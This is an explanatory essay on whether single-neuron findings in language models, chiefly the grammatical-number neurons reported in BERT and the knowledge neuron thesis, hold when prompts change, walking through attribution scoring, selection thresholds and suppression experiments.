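# Do single-neuron findings in language models hold when the prompt changes?

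## What it means to locate a behaviour in one neuron

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that could fill a given place in a text. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the network arrives at those probabilities. They often use localisation, which means identifying the few parts of a model that matter most for some behaviour. In the most ambitious cases, they trace the behaviour to a single neuron. For example, *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's language model BERT has one neuron for singular words like "this" and another for plural words like "these".

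A single-neuron finding always starts from a particular set of sentences. It may also hold for other sentences, or it may describe only the ones that produced it.

### How a transformer predicts a word

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, uses 768 numbers per token. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a plain sum: at any layer, the residual stream equals the starting vector plus whatever all the components so far have added. (They leave out some rescaling steps, which complicate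 the picture a little.)

Two kinds of component add to the vector at each word. Only attention moves information between positions, so the vector at one word depends on it for information about other words. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which many papers call the "feed-forward layer", works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

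Suppose BERT has to fill in the blank in "Carl cures ___ horses". The vector at the blank initially contains no information about horses. Attention has to move the information that the noun is plural to the blank before an MLP block there can respond to it. So even a very clean "plural neuron" depends on earlier components to supply plurality in a form it can detect. That form might differ in another sentence, which is one reason to expect that a single-neuron finding may not hold when the prompt changes.

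### What one neuron reads and writes

The MLP block in each layer of BERT-base expands the 768 numbers at a position to 3,072, applies a simple non-linear function to each one separately, and compresses the result back to 768. A neuron is one of those 3,072 entries. BERT-base has 12 layers, so it has 36,864 neurons. "Neuron 1094 in layer 9" refers to one of these, with both numbers counted from 0.

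In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, and ignoring constant terms, the block computes:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream at one position. The vector kᵢ holds neuron i's reading weights, and the product x · kᵢ is large when x points in roughly the same direction as kᵢ. The function f leaves positive numbers roughly unchanged and maps negative ones to about zero. The result, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation. The vector vᵢ holds the neuron's writing weights, and the neuron adds mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. Suppression means setting mᵢ to zero and observing how the model's output changes. This removes exactly one term from the block's sum, but every later layer then receives a slightly different residual stream.

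Neurons in LLaMA-family models are more complicated. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that each neuron has two reading vectors and that its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. A neuron described as promoting plural words may promote them on some prompts and suppress them on others.

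The usual reason for singling out these entries rather than those of the residual stream, given by Barez and colleagues, is that the MLP's non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which makes the individual entries meaningful as axes. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, where a concept may lie along any direction and involve all 768 entries. Papers use the word "neuron" differently, however. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can refer to a single dimension of any activation, while *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reserves it for an entry in the MLP's hidden layer. "Unit" is a better name for the wider sense, and leaves "neuron" free for the MLP entry.

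A meaningful axis may still have more than one meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, that is, they respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. Barez and colleagues describe how this has led researchers to shift from studying single neurons to studying directions that combine many of them. Polysemanticity can also mislead anyone testing one neuron. If every prompt in the test concerns grammatical number, the test won't reveal any other concepts the neuron responds to.

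### Blanks and continuations

BERT is a masked language model, trained to restore hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-2 and LLaMA process text from left to right and predict what comes next. Their attention draws only on the current position and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains.

Which words a researcher can test depends on whether the model's input includes the text after the gap. BERT can fill the gap in "Carl cures ___ horses" because its input includes the plural noun. GPT-2's input stops at "Carl cures", and both "this" and "these" are fine continuations. GPT-2 therefore has to be tested on predicting the noun, with a prompt such as "Carl cures those ___". That is a different task, since the model now selects from thousands of nouns instead of a handful of determiners (the words, like "this", "every" or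 "two", that introduce a noun phrase). Niu and colleagues therefore left out the determiner-predicting sentences for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. Their pair of number neurons is a finding about BERT, and nobody can repeat the test unchanged on a left-to-right model.

### The test sentences

Some English determiners must match their noun in number, as in "this horse" and "these horses". Linguists call this determiner-noun agreement. It suits localisation work well because the right and wrong answers are clear. "These horses" and "this horses" form a minimal pair, which is two sentences or phrases that differ in one feature, one grammatical and one not.

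The standard collection of such pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets, called paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each. A model passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A program generated the sentences by filling templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The majority vote of crowd workers matched the labels 96.4% of the time.

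Eight of the paradigms concern determiner-noun agreement. They come from three yes-or-no choices: whether the pair varies the noun or the determiner, whether the noun has an irregular plural, and whether an adjective stands in between. GPT-2 got 93.3% of these pairs right, slightly more than individual human raters, who got 92.2%, so there is a behaviour to locate. But a model that only counts short word sequences got 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of what looks like grammar in these sentences can therefore be picked up from which words tend to appear next to each other.

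*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that the templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues concede that the meanings can be implausible (one of their own examples is "Sam ran around some glaciers"), but answer that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the comparison stays fair. That is a good answer if the aim is to compare two probabilities, but it doesn't address the lack of variety, which is the problem that matters for generalisation. A thousand sentences built from one frame provide much less evidence of generalisation than a thousand independent tests would.

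The other relevant dataset, ParaRel, expresses the same fact in different sentence frames, whereas a BLiMP paradigm keeps the frame fairly fixed and changes the words. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel with 328 patterns for 38 relations, an average of 8.63 per relation. For the relation between a television show and its original network, the patterns include "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___".

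Models often gave different answers when the prompt was reworded. BERT-base gave matching answers to only 58.5% of the pairs of wordings, even though Elazar and colleagues had restricted it to a short list of sensible candidates. If the answer changes that often with the wording, the neurons behind it probably are not always the same either.

### The knowledge neuron thesis

The method used to identify the number neurons grew out of research on facts. Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP block works like a memory with keys and values. A neuron's reading weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the text so far, and its writing weights are the value, which raises the probability of words likely to follow. In their illustration, one key fires on phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value raises the probability of "while".

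"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. This supports the idea that neurons respond to something recognisable, but it also means that a typical neuron had several patterns even among its strongest activations.

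Single neurons usually did not determine a layer's output by themselves. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any individual neuron in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value picture, and its title compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that re-describes a model's activations as combinations of a few learned directions.

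Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the bolder claim. They hypothesised that the MLP blocks store factual knowledge, and that a small set of "knowledge neurons" expresses each fact. This is the knowledge neuron thesis. Their search for the neurons behind, say, Dublin being the capital of Ireland goes like this:

1. Collect several differently worded prompts for the fact, from ParaRel.
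2. For each prompt, give every neuron an attribution score, a number estimating how much its activation contributes to the probability of the right answer.
3. Keep the high scorers for each prompt.
4. Of those, keep only the neurons that most of the prompts share.

The search returned an average of 4.13 neurons per fact in BERT-base. Suppressing them cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, against 1.47% for a comparison group that the researchers chose by activation alone, so the scores do find neurons that affect the answer. The small number of neurons per fact often gets too much weight. It partly reflects the search settings, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold until the average fell between two and five.

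In the last step, Dai and colleagues assume that prompts for the same fact share their true knowledge neurons, and that any neurons the prompts do not share are noise, such as neurons for "syntactic or lexical information". If so, rewording a question should leave its neurons the same, a testable prediction that Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) spell out in *Knowledge Localization*. Niu and colleagues later used the same method to look for the syntax neurons it was meant to discard, and concluded that the thesis was "at best, an oversimplification".

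### Four claims in one word

When someone says that a neuron's function "generalises", they could mean any of four things. Suppose that suppressing a neuron makes BERT less likely to choose "those" in "Carl cures those horses".

| The claim | What changes | For example |
|---|---|---|
| It holds for the same words in new sentences | Everything around the words under study | "Some actors buy those horses" |
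| It holds for related words | The determiner or adjective | "Carl cures several horses" |
| It holds in new grammatical constructions | How the words connect | "The horses are tired", where the verb has to agree |
| It holds in natural text and other datasets | Where the sentences come from | A newspaper report about horses |

Evidence that a neuron tracks grammatical number in one setting is not evidence that it does so in another. A neuron might promote only the words "these" and "those", raising their probability in a thousand different sentences without affecting "several". Or it might affect every plural determiner, but only directly before a noun, and play no part in choosing between "is" and "are". A neuron could also pass all of these tests on short template sentences, where only number varies, then respond mostly to something else in ordinary prose. Success on ordinary prose would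 not establish the other claims either, since such prose consists largely of common constructions and provides little evidence about rare ones.

Rephrased facts do not fit neatly into any one row, because a new wording in ParaRel may change the vocabulary, the grammar or both. When the neurons for a fact change along with the wording, that alone does not show whether the vocabulary or the grammar was responsible.

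Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If editing some of its internal activations changes how often it refuses, that supports a claim about refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusal. Suppressing a neuron is the same kind of intervention, so its effect by itself supports a claim only about the prompts tested.

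Whether a finding carries over to another model is a separate question, and the claim has to be worded differently because a neuron's number is arbitrary. The MLP block adds up its neurons' outputs, so swapping neuron 1094 with neuron 5, along with their weights, would not change the model's behaviour. Neuron 1094 in layer 9 of another model therefore has no special connection to the one in BERT. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same observation about attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention component, and suggests five other ways in which parts of two models might correspond. They might do the same job, emerge at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of weights.

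Trott compared nine training runs at each of four model sizes, looking at attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads appeared roughly 1,000 steps into training across runs and model sizes, but their location in the network varied considerably more than their timing.

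## Finding the number neurons while the sentence varies

The easiest of the four claims to test is that a finding holds for the same words in new sentences, because a program can put two fixed words in as many sentences as a researcher likes. Niu and colleagues tested this on BERT using the BLiMP paradigm "determiner noun agreement 2", in which the two sentences of each minimal pair differ only in the determiner. Every sentence contains exactly one of "this", "that", "these" and "those", directly before its noun. Blanking out that word gives prompts like "Carl cures ___ horses".

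Niu and colleagues put this prompt next to "The Capital of Canada is ___" on their project page. In both cases BERT has to prefer one word over another ("those" over "that", "Ottawa" over "Vienna"), so they could reuse the search that Dai and colleagues had designed for facts.

### Scoring one neuron on one sentence

Suppose that a neuron's activation on some prompt is m. Now hold the neuron at some other value z, let the later layers run as usual, and write P(z) for the probability that BERT then gives the right word. P(m) is the ordinary probability, and P(0) is the probability under suppression. The formula for the attribution score is:

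score = m × ∫₀¹ P′(γm) dγ

P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. As γ goes from 0 to 1, γm goes from zero to the neuron's actual activation. The integral gives the average gradient over that range, and multiplying it by m gives the total change in probability.

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 2, and the probability of "those" depends on that activation, z, as P(z) = 0.10 + 0.20z − 0.05z².

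| Activation | Probability of "those" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.2875 | 0.05 |
| 2 (actual) | 0.3000 | 0 |

The gradient falls steadily from 0.20 to 0, so its average is 0.10, and the score is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20.

The bottom row shows why the formula averages the gradient over a range of activations. At the actual activation the gradient is zero, so measuring it only there would suggest that the neuron does nothing, even though the neuron makes "those" three times as probable. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced this kind of average, called "integrated gradients", in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to address this problem.

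The software samples the gradient at evenly spaced points instead of solving the integral. Dai and colleagues used 20 points. In the example, 20 points give a score of 0.19 instead of 0.20, while 4 points would give 0.15. Sundararajan and colleagues describe 20 to 300 evaluations as enough, so 20 is at the low end of that range, but a small error makes little difference when the search keeps only the highest-scoring neurons.

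The score of 0.20 is also exactly P(2) − P(0), or 0.30 − 0.10. Sundararajan and colleagues show that when only one variable changes, its score always equals the change in the output. By the formula, then, a neuron's score is how much the probability of the right word drops when the neuron is suppressed. Because the search selected neurons for this effect, the later suppression experiments add little when they show that suppressing one makes "these" and "those" less likely. The informative results are those for words that the search never used.

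A neuron's score probably matches the effect of suppressing it less closely than the formula implies. Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Handling 36,864 neurons one at a time, with 20 points each, would have taken over six million gradient computations, far too many for 13 seconds. Their software very likely raises all the neurons in a layer together and records each one's gradient along the way. If so, the scores in a layer add up to the probability lost when all its neurons are set to zero. Each score is then one neuron's share of that joint loss, and this share may differ from the loss when only that neuron is set to zero.

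Dai and colleagues also scored neurons only at the position of the blank. Their search would miss a neuron that detects the plural ending at the position of "horses", even if attention then carried the result to the blank. This may partly explain why both number neurons were found late in the network, in layers 9 and 10.

The score is also limited because it uses only the probability of the right word. A neuron that favoured all four demonstratives over words like "the" and "his" would score well on "those" even if it had nothing to do with number. To rule this out, researchers have to compare singular and plural nouns, as Niu and colleagues did.

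### From scores to a short list

Each sentence produces 36,864 scores. Niu and colleagues kept a neuron for a sentence if its score reached at least 20% of the highest score in that sentence. They then kept the neurons that had passed in at least 70% of the sentences for the same determiner and noun. If that left fewer than two neurons or more than five, they lowered or raised the 70% threshold in steps of 5 percentage points until two to five remained.

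Suppose there are ten sentences, and the top score in one of them is 0.20, so a neuron needs 0.04 to pass in that sentence. Neuron A passes in all ten sentences, neurons B and C pass in six each, and no other neuron passes in more than three. If a neuron must pass in 70% of the sentences, only A qualifies, which is one too few. Lowering the requirement to 65% adds no neurons, but lowering it to 60% adds both B and C. The search ends with all three on the same list, although A passed in every sentence and B and C each failed in four.

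Because both thresholds can move, the search almost always finds something. The score threshold depends on the top score, so at least one neuron passes in a sentence even if no neuron has much influence there. The sharing threshold keeps falling until two neurons qualify. The more informative results are how many neurons passed at the original 70% sharing threshold and how far that threshold then had to fall. In this paradigm, an average of 1.86 neurons passed at 70%, and the final threshold averaged 62%. The results were much weaker for GPT-2 on the related task of predicting the noun, where an average of 0.06 neurons passed at 70% and the threshold had to drop to 45%.

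Other researchers have chosen different thresholds. An example in *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication of the fact search, uses 30% for the score and 50% for the sharing. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), which looks at how the neurons of text-retrieval models change with further training, sets the score threshold at 10% of the maximum. It counts how often each neuron passes across the whole dataset instead of using a sharing threshold. That count is the better statistic to publish for a question about changing contexts. In the invented example, it would be 100% for A and 60% for B, whereas the list treats them the same.

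### Comparing whole patterns

Niu and colleagues also wanted a measure that does not depend on thresholds. They treated all the scores for one prompt as a single long vector, the prompt's attribution pattern, and measured how similar these patterns are. To do this, they scaled each pattern to length 1 and placed the n patterns side by side as the columns of a matrix. They then applied singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a matrix down into component patterns, starting with the one that accounts for most of the data. If σ₁ is the largest singular value, then:

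R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

R² is 1 when all the patterns are identical (σ₁² = n) and 0 when they are all at right angles to each other (σ₁² = 1).

For two prompts with broadly similar patterns, R² equals the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The same is true of a larger set if all its patterns are equally similar to each other. The value for this paradigm was 0.56. With 1,000 prompts, that would mean that one common pattern accounts for about 56% of what the neurons contribute (measured in squared scores), and the other 44% depends on the sentence.

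For comparison, the values for BERT on ParaRel's factual relations ranged from 0.21 for a musician's record label to 0.87 for what something is named after. GPT-2's values on determiner-noun agreement were between 0.15 and 0.24. The comparison with facts is loose because ParaRel's prompts differ in wording, whereas the agreement prompts come from very similar sentences, which should make their patterns more alike to begin with.

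A high R² would not show what the shared neurons do, either. All the prompts for "those horses" have the same noun and the same right answer, so neurons that promote the word "those" would raise R² as much as neurons that respond to plurality.

### The sentence swap

The paradigm's 1,000 minimal pairs contain 283 different combinations of a determiner and a noun, such as "those horses". Niu and colleagues put each combination into all 1,000 sentences in place of the original determiner and noun, for a total of 283,000 prompts. For each combination, they ran a complete search on its 1,000 prompts, which had the same two words but different surroundings.

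Every word pair appears in every sentence frame, which is the best feature of this design. For example, "those horses" and "this horse" both follow "Carl cures". If a neuron turns up for plural word pairs and never for singular ones, the subject and verb cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases.

The search found neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every word pair with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 was the singular counterpart. The search found it for 93% of the word pairs with "this", 75% of the pairs with "that", and none with "these" or "those".

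These figures come from the main text and also appear on the conference poster by Niu and colleagues. The paper's appendix instead gives 88% and 81% for the singular neuron. Other neurons' figures also differ by a few points between the two tables, which suggests that the search was run twice, not that there was a misprint. In both tables, the search found the plural neuron every time but missed the singular neuron for a noticeable minority of word pairs. Niu and colleagues suspect that plurals are easier for BERT to identify because its tokeniser often separates the plural ending from the rest of the word.

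The appendix lists 37 neurons that the search returned for at least some word pairs. Only six of them turned up for more than 15% of the word pairs with any one determiner:

| Neuron | "this" | "that" | "these" | "those" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1094 in layer 9 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2096 in layer 10 | 88% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1835 in layer 11 | 92% | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| 2686 in layer 11 | 0% | 85% | 0% | 4% |
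| 1723 in layer 11 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| 2339 in layer 9 | 27% | 3% | 36% | 0% |

Some of these neurons seem tied to one word, such as 2686 to "that" and 1723 to "those". Neuron 2339 turned up mainly for "this" and "these", which both indicate nearness but differ in number. Nobody has shown that it tracks nearness, but the pattern is a useful check on the method. The search can return neurons unrelated to number, so it was not guaranteed to return 1094 for all the plurals and none of the singulars.

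### The neuron they left out

Neuron 1835 in layer 11 is the best candidate for a singular neuron, judging by the appendix figures alone. It appeared for 92% of the word pairs with "this" and 90% of those with "that", more often than neuron 2096 in both cases. Niu and colleagues excluded it because it also appeared for 3% of the word pairs with "these", with very strong scores. They also report that suppressing it, alone or together with 2096, did not isolate grammatical number well.

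If the four determiners are about equally common, each has around 70 word pairs, so that 3% is only about two pairs. The exclusion is therefore based on those pairs and the suppression test. It may well have been right, since a neuron that strongly promotes "these" in some sentences is not a clean marker of the singular. But BERT has at least two neurons that regularly support singular demonstratives, and the finding of only one comes from choosing the cleaner marker.

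Niu and colleagues describe this as their general procedure. They first looked for neurons shared by prompts with the same grammatical property, then manually tested which of these changed the model's behaviour when suppressed. This is a sensible way to find neurons worth studying, but a clean suppression result was part of the reason for choosing 2096 over 1835, so that result is weaker evidence for 2096. The problem is smaller for the plural neuron, which had no close alternative. The runner-up across both plural determiners, 1723, appeared for 66% of the "those" pairs and none of the "these" pairs.

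### How much consistency the search builds in

The 100% for neuron 1094 is the share of word pairs for which it was found, not the share of sentences in which it matters. A neuron counts as found for a word pair if it passes in a large enough share of the sentences, and the final threshold for that share averaged 62%. At that threshold, a neuron could fail in 380 of the 1,000 sentences for every word pair and still have 100% in the table.

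Neuron 1094's true share of sentences is probably higher than 62%, which is best treated as a rough minimum. Adding up the full columns of the appendix table gives an average of 2.2 neurons for each word pair with "these" and 2.1 for each one with "those", barely more than the minimum of two. This suggests that the search had often found 1094 already and kept lowering the threshold to find a second neuron. The second neuron varied a lot. For "these", the most common one was 2339, in 36% of cases, and the rest were many different neurons that each appeared rarely. The tables do not give 1094's actual share, which would answer the question about context most directly.

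The search keeps neurons that recur across sentences, so any neuron it returns for "those horses" will be consistent across sentences with "those horses", at least up to the final threshold. That much consistency is a selection effect and would be there whatever the neuron did.

The agreement between word pairs is different because the rule doesn't force the searches for "those horses" and "these chairs" to return the same neuron. Each search covered 36,864 neurons, so getting neuron 1094 for every plural word pair is a real result. It shows consistency across nouns and across two determiners. The evidence for consistency across sentences is how high the sharing threshold could stay.

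That evidence still shows that different sentences share some neurons. If each sentence used its own set, no neuron would pass in anywhere near 62% of 1,000 sentences, and the threshold would have fallen almost to zero. Luck is also unlikely to explain the result, because with 1,000 independent sentences, random variation would typically move a share of 62% by only about 1.5 percentage points. If Niu and colleagues had selected the neurons on half of the sentences and checked them on the other half, they would almost certainly have got the same answer, since both halves come from the same generator.

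More seriously, a neuron may recur for an uninteresting reason. In a master's thesis at Tohoku University on how knowledge neurons form during training, Ariyama (2024) found neurons that met the criteria even in untrained models, which cannot have learned any facts or grammar. One likely explanation is that every neuron has fixed writing weights, and a few neurons' weights happen to point towards the output for a particular word. Those neurons can make that word more likely in almost any sentence.

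The evidence for neuron 1094 goes beyond its recurrence, and the strongest part is the contrast between singular and plural. The neuron turns up for both "these" and "those", which an accidental link to one word would not explain. It never turns up for "this" or "that", so a general preference for demonstratives would not explain it either. Searches for facts often lack such a contrast. The to-do list of the *knowledge neurons* replication includes adding negative examples, which are prompts that express a different fact in the same way, and the singular word pairs play that role here.

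The contrast still leaves two explanations open, because the singular and plural prompts differ both in the noun and in the word whose probability the researchers measured. Neuron 1094 might be active only when the noun is plural. Or it might be active before singular nouns too, and raise the probability of "these" and "those" but not of "this" or "that". Comparing its activations on "Carl cures ___ horse" and "Carl cures ___ horses" would help to decide between these explanations. The attribution score alone can't, because it depends on both the neuron's activation and its effect on the measured word.

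The 283 searches are also not fully independent. They all used the same 1,000 frames, so anything peculiar about those frames could affect every result. And once the determiner is blank, "this horse" and "that horse" produce the same prompt, so BERT's activations are identical and only the word being scored differs.

### A thousand very similar sentences

BLiMP's sentences are short, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many benchmarks, gives their average length as under 10 tokens. Warstadt and colleagues describe the sentences within a paradigm as structurally analogous, apart from some variation that the grammatical contrast allows. In all the examples of determiner-noun agreement that Niu and colleagues print, the subject and verb vary, but the noun phrase under test comes at the end. None of these examples puts it at the start, as in "Those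 horses kicked Carl", and none is a long sentence with several competing nouns.

BERT could handle sentences like these with a simple rule that prefers a plural determiner when the word after the blank ends in "s". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* tested hand-written rules of this type, which ignore sentence structure, on every BLiMP paradigm. These rules chose the right sentence 84.35% of the time on average and got a perfect score on 14 of the 67 paradigms. With only a thousand or so prompts like "Carl cures ___ horses" as evidence, it would be hard to tell a neuron that responds to an "s" on the next word from one that responds to grammatical number. Irregular plurals and intervening adjectives make it easier to tell them apart, and Niu and colleagues found the same two neurons in the related paradigms that contain such plurals and adjectives.

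Swapping the nouns also produces strange sentences. BLiMP's generator labels its words with semantic features so it can match verbs with suitable nouns, but the swap, as Niu and colleagues describe it, has no such check. Moving "grocery stores" into the example frame would give "Carl cures those grocery stores". Because every word pair goes into every frame, a large share of the 283,000 prompts must be about as odd.

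BERT is unlikely to have read many sentences about people curing grocery stores, so memorised phrases cannot explain why the same neuron keeps turning up. The oddness of the sentences does little harm to the comparison between singular and plural, since both versions are equally odd. It is a bigger problem for extending the finding to ordinary writing. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* points to experiments in which implausible meanings affected people's judgements of whether a sentence was well formed. If something similar happens in BERT, the balance between neurons could differ between sensible and strange sentences.

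The swap establishes that neuron 1094's contribution to "these" and "those" isn't specific to one verb, subject or noun. It recurs for every plural word pair tested, typically in well over half of the frames, and never meets the same standard for a singular pair. For the singular, the evidence supports the weaker claim that neuron 2096 contributes to "this" and "that" for most nouns, alongside at least one other neuron that does so about as regularly. Both results apply to short sentences with a demonstrative directly before its noun.

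## Whether the neuron's effect extends to other determiners and adjectives

The search that returned neurons 1094 and 2096 scored only the words "this", "that", "these" and "those". If the two neurons are involved in grammatical number in general, they should also affect words the search did not score. Niu and colleagues tested 20 such words and report that the effect extends to 12 of them. Nine are determiners: "one", "a", "an" and "every", which go with singular nouns, and "two", "both", "multiple", "several" and "various", which go with plural nouns. The other three are the adjectives "single", "unique" and "sole".

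The remaining eight words ("the", "some", "any", "all", "my", "our", "scattered" and "unified") can precede either kind of noun, so a neuron that served only the agreement rule should have almost no effect on them.

### How the suppression test works

Testing new words requires no new sentences, because a researcher can read off BERT's probability for "several" or "every" at the blank along with the one for "those". Niu and colleagues recorded these probabilities, suppressed one neuron, and recorded them again. They measured the change in each word like this, and averaged it over the prompts:

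effect = (probability after − probability before) / the smaller of the two

| Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | +1 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | −3 |

Dividing by the smaller of the two probabilities gives halving and doubling the same size but opposite signs. An ordinary percentage change would be −50% for halving and +100% for doubling, so rises would look bigger than falls. The measure depends only on the ratio between the probabilities, so a common word like "the" and a rare one like "sole" can go on the same chart.

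The drawback is that a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 and a fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001 both score −1, although the first lowers the word's probability by one percentage point and the second by a hundredth of a point. Many of the tested words must be very unlikely in these prompts. For example, "an" can hardly come before "horse", and few people write "Carl cures sole horses".

Very low probabilities are also noisy. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked at how Pythia-70m, a small left-to-right model, continues "The dogs that the cat sees". The model gave the wrong verb form, "shoots", a probability of 0.00007 and the right one, "shoot", 0.00005. It often made such mistakes with unlikely verbs but never with likely ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore took the logarithm of the ratio between the two forms' probabilities for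 each of 367 verb pairs and combined the results, giving more weight to verbs the model was likely to produce.

Logarithms also help with averaging. Suppose suppression makes a word one and a half times as likely in nine prompts (+0.5 each) and a tenth as likely in one prompt (−9). These scores average −0.45, although the word became more likely in nine of the ten prompts. The natural logarithms of the same ratios average +0.13.

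Another complication is that the probabilities at the blank must add up to 1. If the plural words hold 60% of the probability in some prompt and suppression cuts this to 50%, all the other words together must rise from 40% to 50%. If they share the gain in proportion, each scores +0.25, even if the neuron has nothing to do with any of them. A rise in "this" is therefore weak evidence by itself, and it is more useful to compare it with the change in words like "the", which would gain just as much from this effect.

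Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoid this problem by measuring how much an intervention changes the ratio between the probabilities of two competing words. If "those" goes from 0.30 to 0.15 and "that" from 0.10 to 0.12, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.25, regardless of how much probability went to the rest of the vocabulary.

### The plural neuron and the singular neuron

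Suppressing the plural neuron, 1094 in layer 9, lowered the probability of every plural modifier and noticeably raised that of most singular ones. Words that take either number, such as "the", mostly changed little. If the probability lost by plural words had simply spread across the other words, "the" would have risen along with "this", so the neuron probably lowers the probability of singular words as well as raising that of plural ones. Niu and colleagues call the main changes statistically significant, based on a t-test that has weaknesses.

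The pattern was similar in the three related BLiMP paradigms, including those with an adjective after the blank, where checking the next word for a plural "s" would not work.

However, the 12 new words do not amount to 12 independent tests, because they compete for the same blank and suppressing the neuron removes the same contribution from all of them at once.

Suppressing the singular neuron, 2096 in layer 10, had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Singular modifiers fell, except for "single", "unique" and "sole", and plural ones rose. The claim that the effect extends to adjectives therefore depends only on the plural neuron.

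Niu and colleagues suspect that BERT's tokeniser causes the weaker effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results suggest another explanation, that models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. They used sparse autoencoders to find features (learned directions) that differ between singular and plural nouns. In the word embeddings of three models, they found many features that were higher for plurals and only one that was higher for singulars.

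They then swapped a feature's value between matching sentences, such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". For the strongest feature in Pythia-70m, giving the plural sentence the singular value moved the model's choice of verb 64% of the way to the singular. The reverse swap moved it only 21% of the way to the plural. Gemma-2-2b showed the same imbalance, but in Llama-3.1-8b the imbalance was reversed for the main feature.

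BERT's tokenisation cannot be the whole reason for such an asymmetry, because Pythia's tokeniser does not treat plural endings as separate units. If BERT also defaults to the singular, it can predict "this" without much support from singular neurons, so removing one would make little difference. This explanation fits BERT only partly, because the search found two neurons that regularly support singular demonstratives.

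### Why the answers rarely changed

A word can lose half of its probability and still be BERT's preferred choice. Niu and colleagues measured how often BERT gave the correct determiner a higher probability than the incorrect one, before and after suppression:

| Test sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regular noun, as in "those horses" | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular noun, as in "those oases" | 99.5% | 96.9% |
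| Adjective in between, as in "these gray books" | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Adjective and irregular noun | 97.4% | 95.4% |

The largest fall, 5.2 percentage points, means that BERT's choice changed in about 52 of the 1,000 pairs. Suppression changes the choice only when the two words were already close in probability. For example, if "those" has a probability of 0.30 and "that" has 0.001, halving the first and doubling the second gives scores of −1 and +1, which look large on a chart, but "those" is still 75 times as likely as "that", down from 300 times.

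Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model determines the final output, and that changes this small cannot support the knowledge neuron thesis. This is a fair criticism of the claim that these neurons store the rule, but it would be wrong to infer that their contribution is trivial.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) provide a rough comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. In seven models, they ranked residual stream units by how differently the units responded to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then set the top 1% (768 units in GPT2-XL) to zero. Accuracy across the 67 BLiMP paradigms fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points when random units were zeroed. The average drop for individual models ranged from 0.76 to 20.91 points.

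The models, units and paradigms are too different for a strict comparison, but a fall of 5.2 points is large for so few neurons. Running the same test on randomly chosen neurons in BERT would make the fall easier to judge. The results are consistent with these neurons contributing substantially to a decision to which many other parts of the model also contribute.

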